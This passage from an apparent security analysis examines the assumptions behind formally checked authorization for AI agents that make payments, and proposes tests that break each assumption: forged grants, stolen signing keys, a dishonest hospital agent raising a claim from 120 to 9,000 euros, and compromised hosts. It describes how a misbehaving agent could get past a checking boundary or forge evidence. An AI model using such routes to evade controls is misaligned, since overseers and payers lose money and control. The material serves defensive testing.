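Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues trust several components that their proofs do not cover, including the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the Lean program, and Lean's compiler and runtime. They trust the dispatch path to run exactly the call that the Lean program checked. If that path sent 14,500 euros to the bank after a check on 1,450, every theorem would still be true. They also trust lookup tools, such as the directory that supplies a recipient's address, and whoever issues approvals. The proofs assume that the program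 handles one call at a time.

Another premise is that a boundary around the checking program lets the agent request calls but stops it from changing the policy or issuing approvals. Agenra enforces this boundary inside a single Python process, and according to its paper the enforcement "does not isolate arbitrary Python code". An agent that could run its own code in that process might get around the boundary, so we still have to assume that the host is sound.

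The researchers' own policy shows how a premise can fail unnoticed. It allowed an agent to email a public summary of a private report to one person, once. The summary was supposed to come from a filter that removes the private fields, but the policy required only that the text be classified as public. When the researchers replayed calls that agents had proposed, the policy admitted five whose text had not come from the filter. They added a rule that rejects all five. That rule does not check what goes into the filter, so without another rule, an agent could filter an attacker's text and send the result. The proofs held before and after each change because they cover how the policy is enforced, not what it leaves out.

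The researchers also modelled supplier payments on a small scale. A search through every sequence of up to four steps found no violation under the original policy, but found one when they widened the grant. The model only appends payments to a list, so these results don't show how a real bank would behave. The number of states to search also grows quickly with the number of steps. In the email example, going from six steps to eight increased it from 66,575 to 12.3 million, so an exhaustive search over 20 payments would be infeasible.

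With a proof, confidence in the system's behaviour therefore depends on the proof's premises. A company still has to examine those premises, but a short list of them is easier to examine than every possible sequence of calls.

### What each failure would cost

A company also has to know what it would lose if a premise failed. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2's payment mandates, lists threats that include stolen keys, verifiers accepting one role's key for another role, and a decoy screen that hides what the customer is signing. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a design for approving agents' actions, gives no cryptographic guarantee if an attacker controls the first trust anchor.

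For the invoice example, the consequences look like this:

| Assumption that fails | What an attacker or a misbehaving agent gains | How the company would notice | What still limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right issuer | Valid grants from a party with no right to spend the money, such as marketing or another client firm | The finance department finds payments for which it signed no grant | Limits on what each trust anchor may permit; a spending cap at the bank |
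| Exclusive key | With the department's key, new grants for any amount and account; with the agent's key, whatever is left on its grants | Payments do not match the department's own list of grants | Limits on the trust anchor; an online check with the issuer; the bank's cap |
| Current key | Continued use of a key or grant that the company has withdrawn | An alarm for old keys, or a test payment signed with a withdrawn key | A maximum age for the service's copy of the key list; a withdrawn grant's expiry date; the bank's cap |
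| Faithful grant | Payments within the limits that nobody wanted, up to 40,000 euros in a week | The real supplier asks why nobody has paid | The limits in the grant; a confirmation for each new account number |
| Sound host | Payments that break any limit, because the check no longer runs correctly | The bank statement differs from the service's log | A second check on another machine; the bank's cap |

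The signs in the third column mostly come from records the payment service does not control. The finance department has to compare the bank statement with its own list of grants, because the service's log would show a forged grant as valid, and a compromised service could falsify the log.

The damage from a stolen signing key is limited to one issuer if verifiers accept each issuer's key only for that issuer's agents. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), a proposal for naming agents, is designed this way, so a key stolen from one company gives no power over another company's agents.

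A cap at the bank limits the loss under all five failures. Suppose the bank pays at most 10,000 euros a day from the account. In the earlier example, a thief who copied the finance department's key on Monday at noon could use it for 96 hours, until Friday at noon. That period covers parts of five days, so the thief could take at most 50,000 euros, however many grants they signed. The cap only works if nobody can raise it with the credentials that the payment service holds. It also has to be high enough for normal business, since a few large invoices on one day could reach it.

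### Testing the assumptions themselves

A direct test makes one assumption false on purpose and measures what happens. Zhou and Zhang similarly propose that benchmarks change permissions and service responses while a task is running, and separately count the forbidden actions the system blocked, the forbidden actions that went through, and the permitted plans it wrongly refused.

The company would test the right-issuer assumption by sending the payment service properly signed grants from the wrong parties, such as marketing, another client firm or an unknown company that encloses its own key. The service should refuse them all. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) ran similar tests on their own system, which requires evidence for every step between a user's grant and the final action. Their 32 types of fault included a chain that named itself as the source of authority, a genuine key used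 outside its role, and outdated information about withdrawn permissions. The system let through no harmful actions in 2,560 attacks, while the best of the incomplete versions they compared it with failed in 65.6% of attacks. It also completed all 700 ordinary tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for a decision.

Zheng and Yang, who run the security company ZAST.AI, wrote both the system and the faults. They say the result does not estimate the probability of a real attack, so dividing 3 by 2,560 would not justify claiming a rate below 0.12%. They also say that anyone who steals a key the system accepts as a source of authority defeats its guarantees. Their tests show that the system rejects the wrong issuer, but they do not show what happens when a thief has the right issuer's key.

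In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built and tested a medical reimbursement process in which a patient's agent passes a claim to a hospital's agent, which passes it to an insurer's agent. Each agent signs its requests with its own key, but the evidence of what the patient authorised uses a secret key that the agents share, as in a macaroon. The checks rejected 14 of 15 attacks by outsiders. The remaining attack added a permission to approve the reimbursement, which the check accepted because it compared only the order of the participants and the destination.

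Donno and colleagues then assumed that the hospital's agent was dishonest and had the shared key. The agent raised the authorised amount from 120 to 9,000 euros, recalculated the evidence and signed its request as usual, and the request passed the insurer's checks. The 14 earlier successes gave no indication of this, because those attackers did not have the key. Donno and colleagues conclude that a recipient needs evidence it can trace to the original source. If the patient's side had signed the amount with its own key, the hospital's agent could not have changed it. The study does not cover replacing or withdrawing keys.

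A company can run the same test by giving its own testers a copy of each signing key, one at a time, in a copy of the system that uses no real money. The useful results are how much the testers could have taken and how long it took anyone to notice.

The current-key assumption needs to be tested with a drill. The company withdraws a key without warning the people who run the verifiers, then keeps sending test grants signed with it until the last verifier refuses them. It also counts the legitimate payments that fail in the meantime. The drill should use the emergency procedure, because a routine change can be much slower. Agent Control Protocol, for example, lets the old and new keys overlap for up to seven days in a normal rotation. Regularly testing old keys would also have revealed that Microsoft's services still accepted the 2016 key after its planned retirement.

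To test the faithful-grant assumption, testers can show approvers a screen that differs from the text they are about to sign and count how many notice. They can also use Ajar's method and query the payment service about payments that nobody wants, such as one to a known supplier with a new account number. They can also check whether the limits still apply when one system hands over to another. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a policy lets an agent send one summary to one person, but the credential the agent receives specifies only that it may send mail. The mail service can check the credential correctly and still allow a message to anybody. The payment service's bank credential needs the same inspection.

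To test the sound-host assumption, the company gives testers administrator rights on the clerk's laptop, then separately on the payment service, and records which payments still get through. Researchers have tried parts of this. Metere stopped two of four coordinators during a calculation, Ding and colleagues changed a program after its appraisal, and Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from up-to-date processors. An administrator can run other checks without an attacker. After the agent's twelfth payment, the administrator can restart the payment service, restore Monday's backup or cut the power during the thirteenth payment, and then see how many payments the service lists as remaining.
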